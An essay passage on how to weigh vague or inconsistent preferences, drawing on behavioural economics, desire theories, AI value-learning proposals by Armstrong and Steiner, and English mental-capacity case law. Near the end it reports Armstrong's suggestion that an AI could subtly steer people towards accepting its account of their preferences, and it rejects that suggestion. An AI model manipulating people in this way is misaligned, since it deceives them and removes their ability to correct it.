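When nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with advanced dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest that others could rely on the choices of similar people who decide well. Goldin and Reck (2018) develop a related idea into a statistical method in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*.

Suppose that 40 per cent of a company's customers let it use their data when they have to opt in, and 65 per cent when they have to opt out. If a default never drives anyone to choose the opposite, 40 per cent would share their data under either policy, 35 per cent would refuse under either, and 25 per cent would follow the default. Goldin and Reck assume that consistent choices show what people want, so 40 of every 75 consistent customers, or 53 per cent, prefer to share. Some researchers would count only these customers, because they think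 people who follow the default have no preference that matters. Goldin and Reck also estimate what those people want, using the choices of consistent people who resemble them.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to new employees at a large American company. When employees had to opt in to the pension plan, 49 per cent joined, and when they had to opt out, 86 per cent stayed in. About 63 per cent would therefore have made the same choice under either policy, and 78 per cent of these wanted the pension. After matching employees by pay, age, sex and race, Goldin and Reck estimated that 71 per cent of those whose choice depended on the policy wanted it too. But the estimate fell to 56 per cent in a model where people differ in how much they stand to gain or lose, and accept the default when too little is at stake to be worth the trouble of deciding.

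The lower estimate treats inconsistency as a sign that people don't care much. That may be right for many people faced with a pension form, but it is wrong for the woman and her son. Matching could also mislead an observer about her, because parents who always let their sons manage alone may worry less about them. Those parents would resemble her in age and income but not in what they value. Even a perfect match could improve only the observer's credence about what she wants, and he would still need another way to judge how much it matters to her.

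Goldin and Reck also propose making a decision easier and seeing who becomes consistent. In their invented example, this raises the proportion of consistent customers from 75 to 95 per cent, and the proportion who share under either policy from 40 to 45 per cent. So of every 100 customers, 20 become consistent, and only 5 of those 20 (25 per cent) want to share, compared with 53 per cent of those who were consistent before. For someone with a vague value, this seems better than matching, because the evidence comes from people who were confused themselves. It works only if making the decision easier doesn't also change what people want.

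### Strength over a lifetime

Many desire theorists of well-being hold that satisfying a desire benefits someone in proportion to how strong the desire is when it is satisfied. Mariqueo-Russell objects that the urge to shout at another driver may then count for more than a moderate wish to finish writing a book. And if the writer's enthusiasm dipped on the last morning, finishing would do her much less good than if she had finished the night before. He proposes that the benefit should depend on the desire's average strength over the whole time the person has had it, and should increase with the length of that time.

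This view weights a preference by how long it lasts, however poorly it predicts behaviour. The woman has cared about her son since he was born, so her concern for him would weigh heavily. An answer that changes with each phrasing of the question would weigh little, because each version lasts only minutes. The rule therefore gives different weights to two kinds of preference that both count as incompetent.

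Its weakness is that a mild preference can outweigh a much stronger one by lasting longer. If an observer multiplied strength by days, mildly liking window seats for thirty years, at a strength of 0.5, would score about 5,500. If a man learned yesterday that he has a son, and longs to meet him with a strength of 10, his longing would score 10. Mariqueo-Russell therefore suggests that each extra day should add less than the last, perhaps eventually nothing. If the multiplier is the base-2 logarithm of one more than the number of days, for instance, the man's longing still scores 10 and the preference for window seats scores only 6.7. But if he had known about his son for thirty years and longed to meet him just as much, his longing would score 134. It is hard to believe that meeting his son matters only a thirteenth as much to him because he heard the news yesterday.

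Mariqueo-Russell discusses two other objections. The first is that his view seems to reward people for putting off what they want. He replies that making a thirsty person wait also frustrates her wish to be free of discomfort, but accepts that waiting can increase the benefit if someone is happy to go for a walk at any time before sunset. The second is that, on his view, a desire that triples before someone satisfies it counts the same as one that shrinks to a third. He suspects that people rate the growing desire higher because satisfying it feels better, and desire theorists already deny that feelings settle how well someone's life goes. This reply doesn't address the student in the music appreciation class. If she comes to love Brahms after years of being bored by him, her later desire seems to deserve more weight because she understands the music better, whether or not satisfying it feels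 better.

### Letting people adjust their own weights

Armstrong wants to combine all of a person's preferences into a single utility function that an AI could follow. He starts from partial preferences, the simple comparisons that people make in their heads, and weights each by its intensity. An algorithm would then group similar preferences, extend them to new situations and add them up. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises. For example, a man with both charitable and murderous impulses could do charity work and play violent games online.

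Meta-preferences then raise or lower the weights. If a man is afraid of flying and wishes he weren't, his fear counts for less. The unwilling addict's hatred of his addiction would likewise add weight to his wish to refrain, however rarely he manages it. But meta-preferences don't automatically override other preferences. Armstrong says a vague desire to live up to some formal standard needn't outweigh a strong love for a particular person.

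He would also give less weight to preferences about extreme situations, because people have no experience of them and their concepts may no longer apply. This is sensible for his own examples, which include heaven and hell and a world where plants are conscious. It is riskier for real emergencies, because people can care a great deal about decisions they have never faced. Few people have had to decide whether to report a brother to the police or whether to stay on a ventilator, but these may be the decisions they care about most.

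Bernheim and Rangel doubt that people's choices about their own choices can settle conflicts between them. Suppose a man sets his alarm every night so that he can go for a run, and turns it off every morning. If someone asks him in the evening which decision to respect, he will presumably pick the evening one. But he answers from the comfort of his armchair, which may bias him. One could then ask him whether to trust that answer, and so on without end.

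Armstrong avoids the regress by stipulating a standard method of adding up preferences, which meta-preferences can modify but not replace. He also orders the meta-preferences so that each can affect only those below it. This produces an answer, but the answer depends on a starting method that the person never chose. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, Steiner raises the more practical worry that people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if followed. He therefore trusts a machine less with each extra step that relies on such statements.

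### When people can't judge the outcome

Steiner's own proposal begins with the observation that many competent preferences conflict. He wants bacon and he wants to stay slim, and both desires help to predict what he does. Often, though, the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side. We can predict the dolphin trainers' behaviour far better by supposing that they want a clean pool than by supposing that they want it full of small pieces of rubbish. Steiner calls this a one-sided competent preference, and thinks it is usually what people have in mind when they say that a machine has obviously gone wrong.

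The idea is more useful for vague values than it first appears. The woman's preference for leaving her son to it isn't one-sided, since she steps in 38 per cent of the time. But in every reasonable model of her, she wants him to do well. A family friend who knew more about boys of that age could give great weight to this value, and little to her shifting views about how to help. This approach suits people who know what they want but not how to get it. It helps the retired teacher less, since a wish to do right doesn't settle which reference to write.

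In Steiner's hard case, an AI system has an incentive to produce results that people can't competently evaluate. They then have no competent preference against the results, yet something still seems to have gone wrong. His example is destructive uploading, in which a machine copies someone's mind into a computer and destroys the brain. Similar people might disagree about whether this was good for them, and one person might feel differently after reading the same books in another order. Steiner thinks people's feelings about an AI's decision to upload them or not might depend more on whether they trusted the AI's moral authority than on their own ability to judge whether uploading is good for them.

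He therefore turns to meta-preferences about how the AI reaches its decisions, such as how it interprets people and resolves their conflicts. People often have clearer views about procedure than about outcomes. A patient who can't decide between two operations may be quite sure that she wants a surgeon who listens to her and doesn't earn a bonus from one of them. But people who disagree about uploading may also disagree about whom to trust with the decision, and then their meta-preferences are no more competent than the preferences they were meant to replace.

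Steiner's objection to Armstrong also seems to count against Steiner, who relies on the same unreliable people. He could reply that he wouldn't take their statements about reasoning at face value. He thinks Armstrong's plan lacks an explicit model of the whole person that would keep such judgements consistent. Such a model could treat a rash remark about reasoning as a mistake, but it would still need some standard for what counts as one.

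### How English courts weigh wishes

Judges in England and Wales have to settle such questions with real people in front of them. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone who decides for a person without decision-making capacity must act in that person's best interests, and must consider their wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. A leading case is *In re M; ITW v Z and Others (Statutory Will)* (2009), about a will for an elderly woman. According to Mental Health Law Online, a neighbour had abused her financially. Mr Justice Munby said that the weight of a person's wishes depends on the case, and that a judge should consider

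- how far the person lacks capacity
- how strong and consistent their views are
- how it might affect them to know that others hadn't followed their wishes
- how far the wishes are rational, sensible, responsible and practicable
- above all, how far the court can accommodate the wishes within its overall view of the person's best interests.

In *NT v FS*, in a summary quoted by the Law Gazette, the judge said that a person's wishes carry great weight but that there is no presumption in favour of following them. They may outweigh everything else in some cases and count for very little in others. He also noted that the Mental Capacity Act doesn't rank the factors, though one of them may have "magnetic importance" in a particular case.

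The list groups strength with consistency, although a person can care strongly about something and still give inconsistent answers about it. A better test of a preference's importance is how much it would affect her to know that others had ignored it, because this doesn't depend on how well anyone can predict her behaviour. The test doesn't work for people who would never find out, such as someone whose will is ignored after her death.

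Courts exclude some evidence altogether. The judge in *In re D (Statutory Will); VAC v JAD and Others* (2010) said that an earlier will should have no weight if the person clearly lacked capacity when making it. But the judge in *ADS v DSM* (2017) held that wishes expressed after a person loses capacity can also have great weight. Anyone assessing those wishes must consider the person's capacity at the time, whether their reasons were factually accurate, who might have been influencing them, and how others obtained their views. It is sensible to consider the same factors for any unstable preference.

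In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), doctors wanted to amputate the badly infected foot of Mr B, a 73-year-old man with a severe mental illness, and expected him to die soon if they didn't. He told the judge plainly that he didn't want the operation. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *capacity is not an off switch* explains that he was clearly unable to weigh the medical evidence. The hospital trust argued that the views of someone without capacity are in principle entitled to less weight. Mr Justice Peter Jackson accepted this only in the sense that a person with capacity can refuse treatment, so the question of best interests never arises. He decided that amputating the foot against Mr B's will would not be in Mr B's best interests.

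*Re AB* (2019) is a closer test of how courts treat vague wishes than Mr B's case, because his refusal was clear. A judge had authorised an abortion for a young woman with a learning disability, partly because it was unclear what she wanted. The Court of Appeal overturned the decision. Lady Justice King accepted that the woman had not expressed clear wishes, but said that her feelings were her own and that the judge should have weighed them too. On similar reasoning, a preference can matter even if the person can't state it consistently.

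The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, recommended in 2017 that decision-makers should have to give particular weight to a person's wishes and feelings. Parliament didn't include this requirement when it amended the Act in 2019.

Jason Wasserman and Mark Navin defend a similar idea for American hospitals in *Capacity for Preferences* (2018). When patients lack decision-making capacity, doctors usually turn to a relative or other surrogate, who tries to work out what the patient would have chosen. Some doctors also consider what the patient wants now, but only as evidence of what would be best for the patient or what the patient would once have decided. Wasserman and Navin argue that the patient's present preferences count in their own right, out of respect for the patient's liberty and the patient as a person. A woman with advanced dementia who wants the chair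 by the window should therefore have it unless there is a good reason not to, even if nobody can show that it does her good or that she would have cared about it ten years ago.

### Claims that cost nothing

If important preferences count even when they hardly show in behaviour, people can gain by claiming deep concerns that they don't have. This matters most when someone has to weigh the preferences of different people. In *Combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong says an obvious method is to weight each person's preferences by intensity and add them together. But he points out that many preferences are about how other people live, including what religion they follow. Under that method, a man would gain some power over his neighbours by claiming that their beliefs cause him agony.

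One remedy is to look for signs of concern that are hard to produce on demand. Ten years spent reading about the oceans is better evidence of caring about them than a statement that one always has. Another is to give everyone the same number of points to divide among their concerns, so that claiming more for one means claiming less for another. This discourages exaggeration, but it also treats people as though they all cared equally in total, which is a decision about fairness rather than a fact about them. Neither remedy works very well for people who have had no chance to show what they care about, such as a patient who has been unable to move or speak for years. In these cases, an observer has to rely more on what the person did earlier and on what similar people want.

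Multiplying importance by credence makes such claims, like the wish the son invented for his paralysed mother, more dangerous. Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises his victim an enormous reward for his wallet. Whenever the victim says he doesn't believe the promise, the mugger offers more. Someone could similarly argue that there is a one in ten thousand chance that the woman on the bus has a secret wish, and that it matters to her a million times as much as her seat.

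The simplest reply is that there is a limit to how much anything can matter to her. If that limit is 100, a wish with a credence of one in ten thousand has an expected value of at most 0.01, a fiftieth of the window seat's. Observers can also be more suspicious of larger claims. If a claim ten times as large is a hundred times less likely to be true, it has a tenth of the expected value. Both replies are plausible for one person, because only so much can matter in one life. But observers still have to judge where the limit is, and one who set it too low would undervalue what matters most to her.

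### Speaking for someone's "real" self

Isaiah Berlin described a more serious danger in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Once people believe they know what someone "really" wants, they can ignore what he says, and even bully him, in the name of his real self. Berlin accepted that it might sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good, but he rejected the further claim that they aren't being coerced, because their real selves have agreed to it.

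In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. They think this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and they doubt that such an agent exists. For example, a customer in a cafeteria may take whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the counter, and might still do so with perfect information, attention and self-control. There may be no fact about which he would choose if the layout had no effect on him.

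This is a strong objection to anyone who claims to have found the teacher's hidden answer about the reference. It is less of a problem for those who claim only that the reference matters to her, which can be true even if she has no hidden answer. Steiner gave up the idea that people have a complete ranking in their heads for much the same reason.

Berlin's warning still applies, because even a modest claim about what matters to people can become an excuse to override them. Armstrong suggests that an AI with a safe enough account of a person's preferences might be right to steer the person subtly towards accepting it, because people would otherwise rebel against a machine that told them what they truly wanted. A reader asked why the AI shouldn't just let people change the account, since those who discovered the manipulation would trust the AI even less. The reader seems right, because a person's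 rejection of an account of her preferences is at least some evidence that it is wrong, and steering her towards accepting it would destroy that evidence.

The best protection against people who think they know what someone really wants is probably to separate how much a preference matters from who has the authority to decide. The smoker's wish to quit may deserve great weight from his friends. They can stop offering him cigarettes, and hide his packet if he asks, but that weight doesn't give them the right to lock him in his room. Ignoring his wish because he rarely acts on it wouldn't protect him either, since people would then be assuming that he really wants to smoke.
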